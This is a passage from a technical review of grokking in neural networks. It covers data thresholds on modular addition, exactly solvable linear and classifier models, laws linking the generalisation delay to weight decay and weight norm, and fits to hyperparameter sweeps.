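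Students trained without weight decay still generalised, even though their weight norm rose throughout training. Singh and colleagues present this as evidence against the efficiency theory. It does show that the norm need not fall for a network to generalise. But the theory compares two solutions that produce equal scores, and a network with small starting weights can grow towards the one with the lower norm. The theory also assumes weight decay and a network that learns only from the correct answers, so this experiment does not test the crossing point.

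The results below all concern one-layer transformers on modular addition at two similar moduli, yet the share of pairs that was enough differs severalfold.

| Training procedure | Modulus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a network that has generalised, then reduce the data | 113 | About 70% accuracy with 6–8% of the pairs |
| Start from random weights and train for millions of steps | 113 | Full accuracy with 12% in one run, about 70% accuracy with 16% in another |
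| Start from random weights and train for 40,000 steps | 113 | Failure with 20%, success with 30% |
| Start from random weights and train for up to 30,000 steps | 107 | Failure with 25%, success with 30% |
| The same, with a teacher | 107 | Success with 20% |

A data threshold therefore depends on the whole training procedure, including the starting weights, the source of the answers and the number of steps, so a figure such as "25% for modular addition" is incomplete without those details.

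### Calculating or measuring the critical size

None of these papers calculates a critical size from a description of the task and network. That calculation would need the norms of both the generalising and the memorising solutions. Researchers can work out the generalising solution's norm when they can write that solution down explicitly, as Gromov did for a two-layer network, though training may find a less efficient version. But nobody has a formula for the norm needed to memorise a given number of pairs, and Varma and colleagues say they do not understand the algorithm their networks use to memorise.

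A forecaster could instead measure the norms of both solutions by training some networks on random answers and others on most of the table. These runs are short, and none has to be near the threshold. The estimated dataset size at which the norms cross would still be uncertain, because the norms vary so much between seeds. It would also describe the end state of training, so it would probably be far too low for a budget of 40,000 steps in the reference set-up.

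The quickest way to find the critical size by experiment is to continue training a network that has already generalised, but on less data. Varma and colleagues used 100,000 further steps on their additional tasks, which would take about nine minutes at the speed of the reference run. At modulus 113, this method gives 800 to 1,000 pairs, which is best treated as a lower estimate for training from scratch.

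Near the threshold, even a good estimate can only give the probability that a single run will generalise. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same seeds and changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions, as in 575-lab's repeated run. The overall success rate did not detectably change, but 49 of the 300 runs switched between generalising and failing.

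## Simple models in which the thresholds can be calculated exactly

For some very simple models, a page or two of algebra gives both the data threshold and the delay between memorising and generalising. Nobody can yet calculate the threshold for a network that learns modular addition. Researchers disagree about whether results from the simple models apply to such a network, because most of these models cannot change their internal features.

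### A linear student and a linear teacher

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* studies a network that only multiplies and adds. Each input is a list of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A fixed "teacher" multiplies each number by a hidden weight and adds up the results. The student does the same with its own weights, which are trained on n examples to match the teacher's.

The student's error on an input depends on the differences between its weights and the teacher's. New inputs vary equally in every direction, so errors in all directions count equally towards the held-out loss. A finite training set varies more in some directions than in others, as its covariance matrix records. If ν is the variance of the training inputs in some direction, gradient descent corrects the error in that direction at a rate proportional to ν. After t steps with learning rate η, the losses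 are

training loss = average of ν e^(−4ηνt)

held-out loss = average of e^(−4ηνt)

where the averages run over all d directions and both losses start at 1. If the training inputs barely vary in a direction, an error there hardly affects the training loss, so the student is slow to correct it. On new inputs the same error counts in full. This mismatch causes the delay.

When n and d are large, random matrix theory gives the distribution of the variances, which depends only on r = d/n, the number of unknown weights per example. If r is below 1, the variances lie between (1 − √r)² and (1 + √r)², so the student eventually corrects every error. If r is above 1, the training inputs don't vary in some directions, and the held-out loss never falls below 1 − 1/r. The data threshold is therefore n = d, or one example per unknown weight.

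Late in training, only the slowest directions matter. Both losses then shrink at the rate 4η(1 − √r)², but the held-out loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². The delay is the time it takes to make up that factor:

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

Close to the threshold, halving the distance to r = 1 makes the delay slightly more than four times as long.

### How much of the delay comes from the cut-off

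This student outputs a number rather than choosing among answers, so its accuracy has to be defined. In the paper, an output counts as correct if its squared error is below a chosen cut-off. Accuracy passes 95% when the loss falls to a quarter of that cut-off.

With 1,000 unknown weights, 1,111 examples (r = 0.9) and a learning rate of 0.01, the loss formulas give the following times for different cut-offs.

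| Cut-off for the squared error | Training accuracy reaches 95% | Held-out accuracy reaches 95% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Step 130 | Step 2,100 | 2,000 steps |
| 0.001 | Step 2,400 | Step 22,900 | 20,500 steps |
| 0.000001 | Step 31,400 | Step 74,100 | 42,700 steps |

All three rows describe the same run. The delay formula gives 56,400 steps, the limit for an extremely small cut-off. This is nearly three times too high for a cut-off of 0.001. With a cut-off of 4, there would be no delay because both accuracies would start at 95%.

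At step 2,400, held-out accuracy with the 0.001 cut-off is only 17%, although the held-out loss has already fallen by 98%. The network has been improving on new inputs all along, but most of that improvement doesn't show up in the accuracy measure. The paper therefore calls the late rise in accuracy an artefact of the measure, not a move from memorising to understanding. That seems right for the sudden rise, but the gap between training and held-out loss is real. Late in this run, the held-out loss is about 380 times the training loss.

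The formula gives an infinite delay at the threshold, n = d, but the student would reach a cut-off of 0.001 after about 127 million steps. Tolerating a small error slightly lowers the minimum number of examples the student needs to generalise.

Larger starting weights have the same effect as a stricter cut-off. Making the student's starting weights ten times larger raises its initial loss about 50-fold, which lengthens the delay in the example from 20,500 to 36,300 steps.

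Weight decay of strength γ adds γ/2 to every variance in the exponents, which speeds up learning in the slow directions, but it also pulls the student's weights away from the teacher's and leaves a permanent error. In the example, held-out accuracy never reaches 95% if γ is above about 0.0016. For weak decay, the paper gives an approximate delay of ln(1 + √r)/(2η(1 − √r)²), or 12,700 steps in the example. This formula does not contain γ, so it can't hold for extremely weak decay, where the delay must return to 20,500 steps.

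When there are fewer examples than weights, weight decay can erase the student's random starting weights in directions the data don't cover, but it can't recover the teacher's weights there. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, analyse linear models with more weights than examples. In their simplest case the teacher always outputs zero, so the student only has to lose its starting weights. They prove that such models can fit their training data early, stay poor on new data and eventually generalise, with a delay that becomes arbitrarily long as weight decay gets weaker. They also note that the earlier analysis of linear regression lacks formal guarantees.

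### Separating the training points from the origin

Beck and colleagues' model has a different threshold, at two examples per coordinate. It sorts points into two classes that differ along one axis and vary randomly along d others. The problem reduces to one where every point has the same label and the classifier computes a score S·x + b from the d noisy coordinates x. A negative score is correct. The right solution is to ignore the noise and make b very negative, but the classifier can also fit its training points by using S.

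If a plane through the origin leaves all the training points on one side, the classifier can keep lowering its loss by making S longer in the direction pointing away from them, so it never stops relying on noise. If no such plane exists, lengthening S in any direction eventually worsens the score of some training point. S then settles at a finite length while b keeps growing, and accuracy on new points approaches 100%.

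A counting argument gives the probability that such a plane exists. Each training point divides the possible choices of S into those that put it on the correct side and those that don't. With n points in d dimensions, these divisions cut the space of choices into

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

regions, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The noise is symmetric, so each point is as likely to be x as −x, which makes 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. Each region fits exactly one pattern, so the probability is the number of regions divided by 2ⁿ. For example, four points in two dimensions give four lines and eight regions. There are 16 sign patterns, so the probability is one half.

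This is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For large d, it drops from nearly one to nearly zero around the threshold n = 2d.

Just above the threshold, the data almost allow a separating plane, so S becomes very long before it settles. Because b grows only with the logarithm of time, the time it takes to outweigh S grows exponentially with the length of S, which is why the delay has no upper limit.

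Beck and colleagues make this explicit by replacing the training set with its two most extreme points. With r = d/n as before, the length of S times the size of the noise settles near ln(1/(1 − 2r)), and b is about −ln(ηt/2). To reach 95% accuracy, b has to be 1.645 times as large as the noise term, which gives

generalisation time ≈ (2/η) × (1 − 2r)^(−1.645)

With 1% more examples than the threshold and a learning rate of 0.01, this is about 400,000 steps. For 99% accuracy, the exponent becomes 2.33 and the time is about 9 million steps. The exponent depends on the accuracy level as well as the model, so exponents measured in different experiments may not be directly comparable. Beck and colleagues instead measure when the losses reach a fixed low level, and find that these times grow faster than any power.

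The calculation assumes strong noise, so that S reaches its full length early. In the paper's simulations with plain gradient descent, long delays required both strong noise and closeness to the threshold. With Adam, a relative of AdamW, substantial delays also appeared when the noise was weaker.

Accuracy falls gradually on the other side of the threshold. When a separating plane exists, the final accuracy depends on the margin, the distance between the plane and the nearest training point, and is still close to 100% when the margin is tiny. An experiment that counts 95% as success would therefore find a threshold slightly below two examples per coordinate.

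Changing the loss can move the threshold much further. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the classifier's output scores, which lowers the threshold from two examples per coordinate to one. Between one and two examples per coordinate, the classifier overfits before it generalises, and the delay grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero.

### Classes with a gap between them

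In the simplest model of *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, the inputs are single numbers. The two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, with an empty gap from −g to g, and the network learns only where to put the boundary. Training moves the boundary towards a resting point close to the average of the training inputs. Held-out error is exactly zero once the boundary is inside the gap, so the network generalises perfectly if

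|average of the training inputs| < g(1 + λ₂) + λ₁

where λ₂ and λ₁ are the strengths of penalties on the square and the absolute size of the boundary's position. Call the right-hand side G. The inputs lie on average one unit beyond the edge of the gap, with an exponential distribution. For large training sets, about half then meet this condition when there are 0.23/G² examples per class. With g = 0.04 and no penalties, that is 142 examples per class.

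The delay again grows without limit near the threshold, but much more slowly than in the other models. Without the λ₂ penalty, each tenfold reduction in the distance between the resting point and the edge of the gap adds only 2.3 units of time (steps times learning rate) to the delay. So knowing the threshold exactly isn't enough to predict how steeply the delay grows near it.

The paper's second model puts the classes in two D-dimensional balls. Just before perfect generalisation, the held-out error shrinks in proportion to the remaining time raised to the power (D + 1)/2, which physicists call a critical exponent. The delays fall into two groups, depending on whether a run reaches zero error while the useful weight is still growing or only after the other weights have decayed, so hardly any individual run may have a delay close to the average.

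The paper tested the exponent on rule 30, a local rule that updates each cell in a row based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three networks with fixed random features had exponents between 0.75 and 0.85, which changed little with regularisation. A version of the formula that allows for inputs bunched at the edge of each class agreed reasonably well with two of the three. When the features could also change, the exponent was about 2.5 without regularisation and 0.7 to 0.9 with it. The formula does not predict this dependence on regularisation, and it was not expected to apply once the features could change.

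### A sudden change in the hidden units

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, do include feature learning. Their first network learns a target with a linear part and a smaller cubic part. Training adds random noise to every step and continues until the distribution of the weights stops changing. Whether the hidden units pick up the target's direction depends on one combination of settings:

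u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of input coordinates, N the number of hidden units, σ² the noise and σₐ² the typical sum of the squared output weights, over all hidden units, in the absence of data. For the target they tested, the change comes at u ≈ 30.2. Solving for n gives the data threshold:

n ≈ 5.5σ² × √(dN/σₐ²)

Their main experiment had 150 coordinates, 700 hidden units and σₐ² = 8/700. For a noise level of 0.18, the formula gives a threshold of 3,000 examples. When they used 3,000 examples and varied the noise, the cubic part began to appear at about 0.18. They estimate that a network with fixed features would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

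Before the change, every hidden unit fluctuates around a state that does not depend on the target's direction. At the threshold, a second state becomes equally favourable, and some units move into it while the rest stay in the first, like droplets forming in vapour. Physicists call this a first-order transition because the new state is already clearly different from the old one when it appears.

Rubin and colleagues also treat modular addition, with units that square their inputs. The corresponding combination is u = 2σₐ²p²/(Nσ⁴). At modulus 401 with 1,000 hidden units, they calculate that units start to adopt single-frequency waves when the noise falls to 0.227, and that nearly all have done so at 0.175. But this calculation always uses the whole table for training, so it gives a noise threshold but not the share of the pairs a network needs.

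The theory does not predict a delay either, because it describes the end of training and replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and held-out data. Rubin and colleagues looked for a delay in a separate experiment with 600 examples. Their networks with 700 hidden units showed a sharp, late drop in held-out loss during a run of 7 million epochs. This supports a link between the transition and grokking, but it doesn't test a formula for the delay.

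### The same phenomenon or only the same curve

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near a critical point, where the memorising solution is only slightly unstable and training stays close to it for a long time. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, reaches a similar conclusion from the solvable models. Modular addition is consistent with this view, since generalisation takes longer with less data and, below some training fraction, does not happen within any training budget tried. Beck and colleagues' model also reproduces the rise and later fall in held-out loss seen in Power and colleagues' division run, and when it is trained with Adam, its accuracy stays at chance for a while before rising.

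*Grokking in Linear Estimators* also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 48 and found some indication that the delay before generalising grew as the inverse square of the distance to a threshold, as in the linear model. But the threshold was estimated from the data, and the linear model's formula does not predict it. That formula, one example per input coordinate, would put the threshold at 96 of the 2,304 pairs (4%), whereas the network failed to generalise when trained on less than half of the pairs.

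A linear network that receives the two numbers as separate symbols can't learn modular addition from any amount of data. Its score for an answer is the sum of one term that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second. Over the whole table, the scores of the right answers add up to a total that contains every term exactly once, and so do the scores of the answers that are one too high. The two totals are therefore equal, so the right answer can't have the higher score in every cell.

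Fixed non-linear features can represent the table, but Mohamadi and colleagues' bound suggests that they hardly help to generalise from part of it. Before the transition, the kernel of Rubin and colleagues' network gives equal weight to (p − 1)² patterns, or 12,544 at modulus 113, so learning with it requires a number of examples comparable to the whole table. A network that already had the waves for five key frequencies would need to combine only a handful of useful features, and by the linear rule a few dozen examples might be enough. The measured thresholds lie between these extremes. The amount of data the network needs to find the waves probably determines them, but the models with exact formulas for the delay do not include that step.

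A long delay is also only weak evidence that a network is near a data threshold. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a classifier with one reliable input of strength s and d inputs of pure noise. The weight on the reliable input is the product of two adjustable numbers, so it grows slowly from a small start. The classifier first fits its training set largely with the noise, then gradually shifts to the reliable input. Without weight decay, this takes time roughly proportional to 1/(s(1 − r)), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where r is again d/n. Making the signal ten times weaker therefore lengthens the delay about as much as moving ten times closer to the threshold at r = 1.

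In Gning and Dohmatob's model, weight decay can also prevent generalisation even when there is enough data. With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and s = 0.01, the reliable input has to reach 83% of its full strength for 95% held-out accuracy. A weight decay of 0.0001 limits it to 90%, which is enough, but 0.001 reduces it to zero. They conclude that different mechanisms can produce similar learning curves.

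The critical-point view therefore plausibly explains why delays grow near a threshold, but it is unproven for modular addition, and a delay alone can't confirm it. One way to distinguish the two views would be to freeze a network's embeddings and hidden units as soon as it has memorised its training set, then train only the output layer. If the network still generalised late, a model with fixed features could explain the delay. Mohamadi and colleagues' finding that the kernel changes drastically after memorisation suggests that the network would not generalise at all.

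## Estimating the delay from weight decay and the weight norm

Networks that learn modular addition usually reach their largest weight norm around the time they memorise the training set. By the time they generalise, the norm has fallen well below that peak. If a network generalises once its norm reaches some lower level, the delay is the time weight decay takes to bring the norm down. The experimenter chooses both the weight decay and the learning rate, so this would give a formula for the delay in training steps.

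### The basic law

At every step, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. After memorisation the gradients are small. Without them, one step would multiply the squared weight norm V by (1 − ηλ)², which is about 1 − 2ηλ, so V would fall exponentially. If V_mem is the squared norm at memorisation and the network generalises when V reaches V*, then

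delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2ηλ)

With the reference settings, ηλ is 0.001, so the squared norm halves every 347 steps and falls to a fifth of its starting value in 805 steps. The norm itself follows the same law with ηλ in place of 2ηλ, because squaring a ratio doubles its logarithm.

Doubling either the weight decay or the learning rate should therefore halve the delay, if the norms stay the same. The norms matter much less, because they enter the formula through a logarithm. Multiplying the squared norm at memorisation by ten would lengthen the delay by only 1,150 steps.

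The derivation's weak point is its assumption that the gradients are zero. If they were, weight decay would shrink all the weights in proportion. In a ReLU network without bias terms, that multiplies every score by the same factor, so the highest score stays the highest and accuracy never changes. The gradients must therefore keep changing the weights' direction while weight decay shrinks them, and the law does not describe how long this change in direction takes.

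### From a sketch to proofs

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed the law in *Omnigrok* after training networks with their weight norm held at different values. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. Held-out loss was lowest in a band of moderate norms and rose on both sides. A network whose norm is above this band can fit its training set quickly. Weight decay then slowly reduces the norm into the band, where the network generalises.

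Arithmetic tasks show the effect without any special starting weights, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute this to the embeddings. The rest of the network has to classify on the order of p² separate pairs when the embeddings are disordered, but only on the order of p sums when they are well ordered, and classifying the sums takes a smaller weight norm.

They varied weight decay in the reference set-up, with 30% of the pairs at modulus 113. Generalisation time was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude, although some seeds consistently took longer than others. By this relation, 575-lab's run would take about 100,000 steps to generalise at a weight decay of 0.1. On a set of 1,000 handwritten digits, with starting weights nine times the usual size, the relation held only for weight decays between about 0.1 and 1. Below that range, the networks generalised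 sooner than the relation implies.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that delayed generalisation occurs in several simple settings when the starting weights are large and weight decay is small. Early in training, the network tends towards solutions that overfit, but a different tendency late in training quickly corrects them. Weight decay is one source of this late tendency. They also note that a tendency towards larger margins, or towards solutions around which the loss rises less steeply, can have the same effect, though the transition may be less sudden.

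*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes the process more generally, as two phases on different timescales. The weights first follow ordinary gradient descent until they fit the training set. They then move slowly along the surface of solutions that fit it, in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. Musat derived the same second phase.

This picture removes the contradiction in the simple derivation. Weight decay pulls the weights straight towards zero, and the gradient cancels the part of the pull that would worsen the fit. The remaining part runs along the surface, so it can change the direction of the weights as well as their size. If the pull makes an angle φ with the surface, the squared norm shrinks at the rate 2ηλ cos²φ, so 2ηλ is the maximum rate. At 60 degrees, the rate is a quarter of the maximum.

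The analysis by Boursier and colleagues covers regression, where a network can fit its targets exactly. With cross-entropy, the loss approaches zero only as the network's scores grow without limit, so no finite weights reach the surface of perfect solutions. The reference run uses cross-entropy, so the two-phase description applies to it only by analogy.

### Forecasting at memorisation time

One group tested the law in three papers, published in March, May and June 2026. The March paper, by Truong and colleagues, covers 293 runs, 258 of them on modular addition. Most used a one-layer transformer of the reference size, trained on half of the pairs in batches of 512.

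The forecasting procedure starts when training accuracy reaches 99%. It records the squared weight norm, tracks it for another 50 to 100 steps, and fits an exponential curve that levels off at a floor. The forecast delay is the logarithm of the ratio of the starting value to the floor, divided by the fitted rate.

The procedure's error over 60 seeds was 34.6%. Most of this is a constant bias that a correction factor could remove, since the forecasts were 34% too long on average and only three were too short. But all 60 runs used the same settings, at modulus 97, and their delays varied by only about 19%, so forecasting the average delay every time would have given an error of about 15%. This test therefore doesn't show that measuring the norm improves a forecast.

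Comparing runs with different settings is a better test, and the formula captures only part of the variation between them. From modulus 53 to modulus 127, the average measured delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, while the formula's value fell only from 1,679 to 1,004. Modular multiplication at modulus 97 had a delay about 3.5 times as long as that of addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to its larger norm ratio, but the average norms they report would account for a delay only about 20% longer.

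They also describe a lower limit on weight decay, because no network generalised within 15,000 steps at 0.01 or below. They attribute this to the lack of a gap between the norms at the start and end of those runs. A simpler explanation is that the runs were too short, since at a weight decay of 0.01 even the basic rate would reduce the squared norm by only 26% in 15,000 steps.

The evidence for the upper limit is more convincing. At a weight decay of 2, only three of ten networks generalised, all after a long delay, and at 5 none did. Weight decay this strong keeps the norm low from the start, so the network never reaches the high-norm state that the law assumes as a starting point. The limit depends on the set-up, since full-batch networks in the May paper generalised in about 1,400 steps at a weight decay of 2.

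### Calibrating the law on one setting

The May paper, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, adds a correction factor κ to the rate:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ)

It takes κ and V* from ten runs at modulus 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. V* is the median squared norm at which held-out accuracy first reaches 50%. The formula had an average error of 17.7% on the 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays, which are a much harder test than the 60 seeds in the March paper. The average error for each of the nine settings among these runs ranged from 10% to 31%.

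Most of this accuracy comes from the learning rate and weight decay alone. One-layer transformers took about 3,000 steps to generalise at the calibration setting. Scaling that number in inverse proportion to ηλ, without measuring any norm, gives forecasts that differ from the median times at the nine settings by 23% on average. This comparison favours the simple rule a little, because medians leave out some of the variation between seeds. Measuring the norm therefore seems to help only modestly, and mainly at weak weight decay, where networks memorise with larger norms and the simple rule forecasts times up to 39% too short.

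For one-layer transformers κ is about 0.24, and the squared norm at memorisation is typically five times its value at generalisation. Applied to the reference run, these numbers give

delay ≈ ln 5 / (2 × 0.24 × 0.001) ≈ 3,350 steps

The measured delay was 9,881 steps, nearly three times the estimate. The choice of ratio can't account for the difference. Across 15 groups of one-layer runs, the ratio lay between about 4.1 and 6.5, which gives estimated delays of 2,900 to 3,900 steps. At this rate of shrinkage, the squared norm would have to fall by a factor of 115 to produce the measured delay.

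### Why one paper found faster shrinkage and the other slower

In the March paper, Truong and colleagues report that AdamW shrinks the norm 41% faster than the basic rate, while the May paper reports shrinkage about four times slower than that rate. Much of this conflict comes from the choice of baseline. The March paper compares a measured rate of 0.00141 per step for the squared norm with ηλ, the basic rate for the norm itself. The right comparison is 2ηλ, or 0.002, so shrinkage in the March runs was also slower than the basic rate, at 70% of it.

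The remaining difference, between 0.70 and 0.24, probably comes largely from the different curves used in the two fits. The March fit lets the squared norm level off at a floor, whereas the May fit assumes that it keeps falling exponentially. If the squared norm starts at 10,000 and its distance from a floor of 1,000 shrinks at a rate of 0.0014 per step, it is about 1,135 after 3,000 steps. An exponential with no floor would need a rate of only 0.0007 per step to fall by the same amount in that time.

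The May paper also tried a curve with a floor. This curve fitted better and raised the correction factor to between 0.31 and 0.86, depending on the network and settings, a range that includes the March value. The May training recipe also differed from the March one in using full batches and 40% of the pairs.

The factor of 0.24 is therefore best read as an average speed over the whole delay. Replacing it with 0.70 and keeping everything else the same would give an estimate of about 1,150 steps for the reference run, even further from the measured value. The rate, the floor and the threshold norm have to come from the same fit.

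Both papers argue that AdamW's gradient step can only speed up the shrinkage, but their measured rates suggest that it slows the shrinkage down. Even after a network fits its training set, cross-entropy keeps pushing the weights to grow, which makes the scores larger. According to the May paper, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that gradients in such networks align strongly with this direction, which changes the size of the weights but not the predicted answers. Such gradients oppose weight decay and slow the fall of the norm.

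### Changing the norm during training

A formula based on the weight norm can predict the delay even if the norm is only correlated with generalisation. The May paper tested whether the norm itself affects generalisation by intervening at the moment of memorisation, with three runs for each treatment. The untreated networks all generalised within about 4,000 steps. When the experimenters froze the norm at its memorisation value, or switched off weight decay, no network generalised within 30,000 steps.

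In a third treatment, they multiplied all the weights by 0.9 once and let training continue. This took the norm part of the way to its target, so by the formula the network should have generalised about 420 steps sooner. Instead, the median delay was 80 steps longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 longer. Three runs are very few, but the result doesn't fit the idea that the delay is just the time the norm takes to fall.

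The paper's explanation is that the weights must also change direction. In the runs that generalised, the weights had turned about 47 degrees from their direction at memorisation by the time held-out accuracy rose. In the failed runs, they had turned only about 12 degrees by the end. Multiplying all the weights by 0.9 shrinks them without changing their direction.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the June paper, went further by holding the norm at several values. Its main network had two layers and no attention, and learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the pairs. Without this control, it generalised at a norm of about 54.6. Once the network had memorised the training pairs, the experiment rescaled the weights after every step to keep their norm at a chosen multiple of that value, while their direction could still change. A second network had one attention layer and no normalisation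 layers. Each condition had 16 seeds.

| Norm, relative to its usual value at generalisation | Median steps, two-layer network | Median steps, attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,492 | 718 |
| 100% | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 115% | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 120% | | 99,920 |
| 130% | 27,925 | |

Nearly all the networks generalised at every norm imposed. A few runs at 130% of the usual norm reached the limit of 30,000 steps first, but with a longer limit every network at that norm generalised, so generalisation on this task does not require a particular norm. For the two-layer network, the time to generalise grew exponentially up to 125% of the usual norm, by a factor of about 2.1 for every 10% of extra norm, and more slowly beyond that. The growth rate was nearly the same for four moduli between 41 and 71. For the attention network, 10% more norm multiplied the time by about 4.7.

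The networks that failed to generalise in the May paper may therefore have needed far more than 30,000 steps, since they were frozen at more than twice the norm at which they would normally have generalised.

The row at 100% is the strongest evidence against the basic law. These networks had the right norm from soon after memorisation, so by the law they should have generalised almost at once. But they took about as long as networks whose norm fell naturally, so the fall in the norm can't account for the delay. More plausibly, the network needs thousands of steps to build the general solution, and a high norm slows this down.

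The June paper also considered whether holding the norm low is equivalent to strong weight decay. It found no difference between the two for norms below the usual value. For norms above it, the paper argues that the long delays are a separate effect, because no weight decay leads to generalisation at such high norms. But it compared only weight decays from 1 to 8, and elsewhere it reports that networks trained with a weight decay of 0.3 generalise at a norm of about 63, almost exactly the norm in the 115% row. If time is inversely proportional to weight decay, such a network would take about 13,600 steps, compared with 13,426 in the table. The long delays at high norm may therefore be the same effect as weak weight decay, and a few runs at 0.3 would settle the question.

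### Generalisation while the norm rises

Several groups dispute that the norm controls generalisation at all. The June paper summarises their findings:

- Golechha (2024) saw delayed generalisation on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising, and concluded that the norm is only correlated with it.
- Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) produced it with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and the norm often grew as the network generalised. Extra depth could also produce it without any explicit penalty.
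- Minegishi and colleagues (2023) found sparse subnetworks that generalised faster than dense networks with the same norm.
- Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the important quantity is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights, which they call the effective learning rate.

In a similar case in *Omnigrok*, a network predicting a property of molecules from 200 examples, with starting weights three times the usual size, showed a sharp late drop in held-out loss at around step 10,000, although weight decay was zero. The basic law gives an infinite delay for such a run. The law can therefore estimate only the delay that weight decay causes, and other influences on training can make the network generalise sooner.

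The held-norm experiment is evidence that the effective learning rate is not the whole explanation, at least for its two-layer network. Raising the norm from 85% to 130% of its usual value reduces the relative size of an update by only about a third, but made the network 19 times slower. Raising the learning rate eightfold changes the relative update size far more, but made training only about two to three times faster.

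Normalisation layers also limit the law. A LayerNorm layer rescales the signals passing through it to a standard size, so the weights before it can grow or shrink with little effect on the output. The June paper found that in a transformer with LayerNorm, the total norm at generalisation varied by 15–17% across training fractions. Only the norm of the output weights, which come after the last LayerNorm, stayed nearly constant. Holding any one group of weights above its usual norm delayed generalisation by a factor of about two at most.

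The formula worked well in the May paper, even though its one-layer transformer contains LayerNorm and much of the total norm therefore has no direct influence on the answers. One possible reason is that the total norm reflects how much weight decay has acted on the network so far. It could then help predict the delay without causing it. The reference network has no LayerNorm, so the attention network in the table above is a closer match to it.

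The evidence from sparse parity is mixed. In this task, the network takes a string of bits and must output whether an odd number of a few particular bits are ones, but the input doesn't indicate which bits count. In all 15 of the March paper's parity runs, the network generalised as soon as it memorised, or earlier, and its squared norm ended 1.6 to 2 times higher. Truong and colleagues count this as a successful prediction, because they expect no delay unless the norm falls. This is weak support, since a network that never passes through a memorising phase would have no delay anyway.

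In the June paper's parity runs, by contrast, networks generalised late. As on modular addition, changing the learning rate fourfold changed the time to generalise about fourfold but the norm at generalisation by only 3%. However, the norm at generalisation depended on the amount of training data, so a threshold norm measured with one training set may not apply to another on this task.

### The missing effect of training-set size

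The law contains the learning rate, the weight decay and two norms, but not the number of training examples. It could still account for the effect of data if less data led to a lower norm at generalisation or a higher norm at memorisation, but the measurements don't support either possibility.

At modulus 59, the June paper found that the norm at generalisation stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. Even at the slow rate in the May paper, that difference changes the predicted delay by only about 120 steps. The norm at memorisation probably rises with more data, since Varma and colleagues found that memorising more examples takes a larger norm. The law would then wrongly predict a longer delay with more data.

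The measured delays at modulus 113 show how much the estimate leaves out. With 50% of the pairs, the average delay in the March paper was 671 steps. With 40%, the May paper's networks generalised at a median of 2,600 steps. The reference run, with 30%, had a delay of 9,881 steps. The three recipes also differ in batch size and network details, so the amount of data may not explain all of the increase, but the direction and size fit what Power and colleagues found when they varied only the amount of data.

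Training-set size may also explain the formula's worst failure, at modulus 53. The May paper's networks trained on 40% of the pairs at that modulus, which is probably close to the data threshold. They generalised at a median of 8,100 steps, while 575-lab's run with half of the pairs took 1,637 steps.

The same problem affects any test that changes the modulus but keeps the training fraction fixed. The measured thresholds suggest that the threshold is a smaller share of the table at larger moduli. If so, a fixed fraction lies further above the threshold as the modulus grows, and the delay shrinks. That matches the March paper's sweep, in which the delay fell much faster with the modulus than the formula allows.

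Liu, Michaud and Tegmark did derive a version of the law that includes data, for a small network learning ordinary addition. They described training as movement on a map with two coordinates, the logarithm of the norm and the disorder of the embeddings. After memorising, the network drifts towards smaller norms until the training loss begins to rise. It then moves along this boundary towards ordered embeddings. The total time is

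t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηλ)

Here L is the distance to cover in the logarithm of the norm, h is the disorder to remove, and θ describes the slope of the boundary. With less data, θ is larger, so the second stage takes longer. The boundary led to the general solution with 45 or 55 training examples but not with 25 or 35, so on this account the network would never generalise with those smaller sets. The formula therefore connects the delay to the data threshold.

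If the squared norm falls to a fifth of its initial value in the reference run, L would be about 0.8, which accounts for 805 steps. The other 9,000 or so would have to come from h tan θ, which the basic law leaves out. But finding θ requires training many networks to convergence at fixed norms and fixed levels of disorder, and the experimenter has to know the right embeddings in advance to set those levels.

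## Fitting the training time to hyperparameter sweeps

A forecaster can also train networks with many combinations of settings (hyperparameters), record when each one generalises, and fit a formula to the times. This requires no theory of why networks generalise late. Unlike the weight-norm formulas, the fitted formula can give a forecast for a new combination before training starts.

### A power law from 384 configurations

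Kataria trained networks without attention, which pass the embeddings of the two numbers through two hidden layers of ReLU units. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The sweep combined three widths (128, 256 and 512), four training fractions (30%, 50%, 70% and 97%), four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03, and four weight decays from 0.1 to 3. That makes 384 configurations. Each ran once, with AdamW and full batches, for up to 150,000 steps. In 28 of them training broke down, 59 did not reach 95% held-out accuracy, and 297 generalised. For those 297, the fitted formula is

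generalisation time ∝ width^(−0.27) × (training fraction)^(−2.04) × (learning rate)^(−0.50) × (weight decay)^(−0.64)

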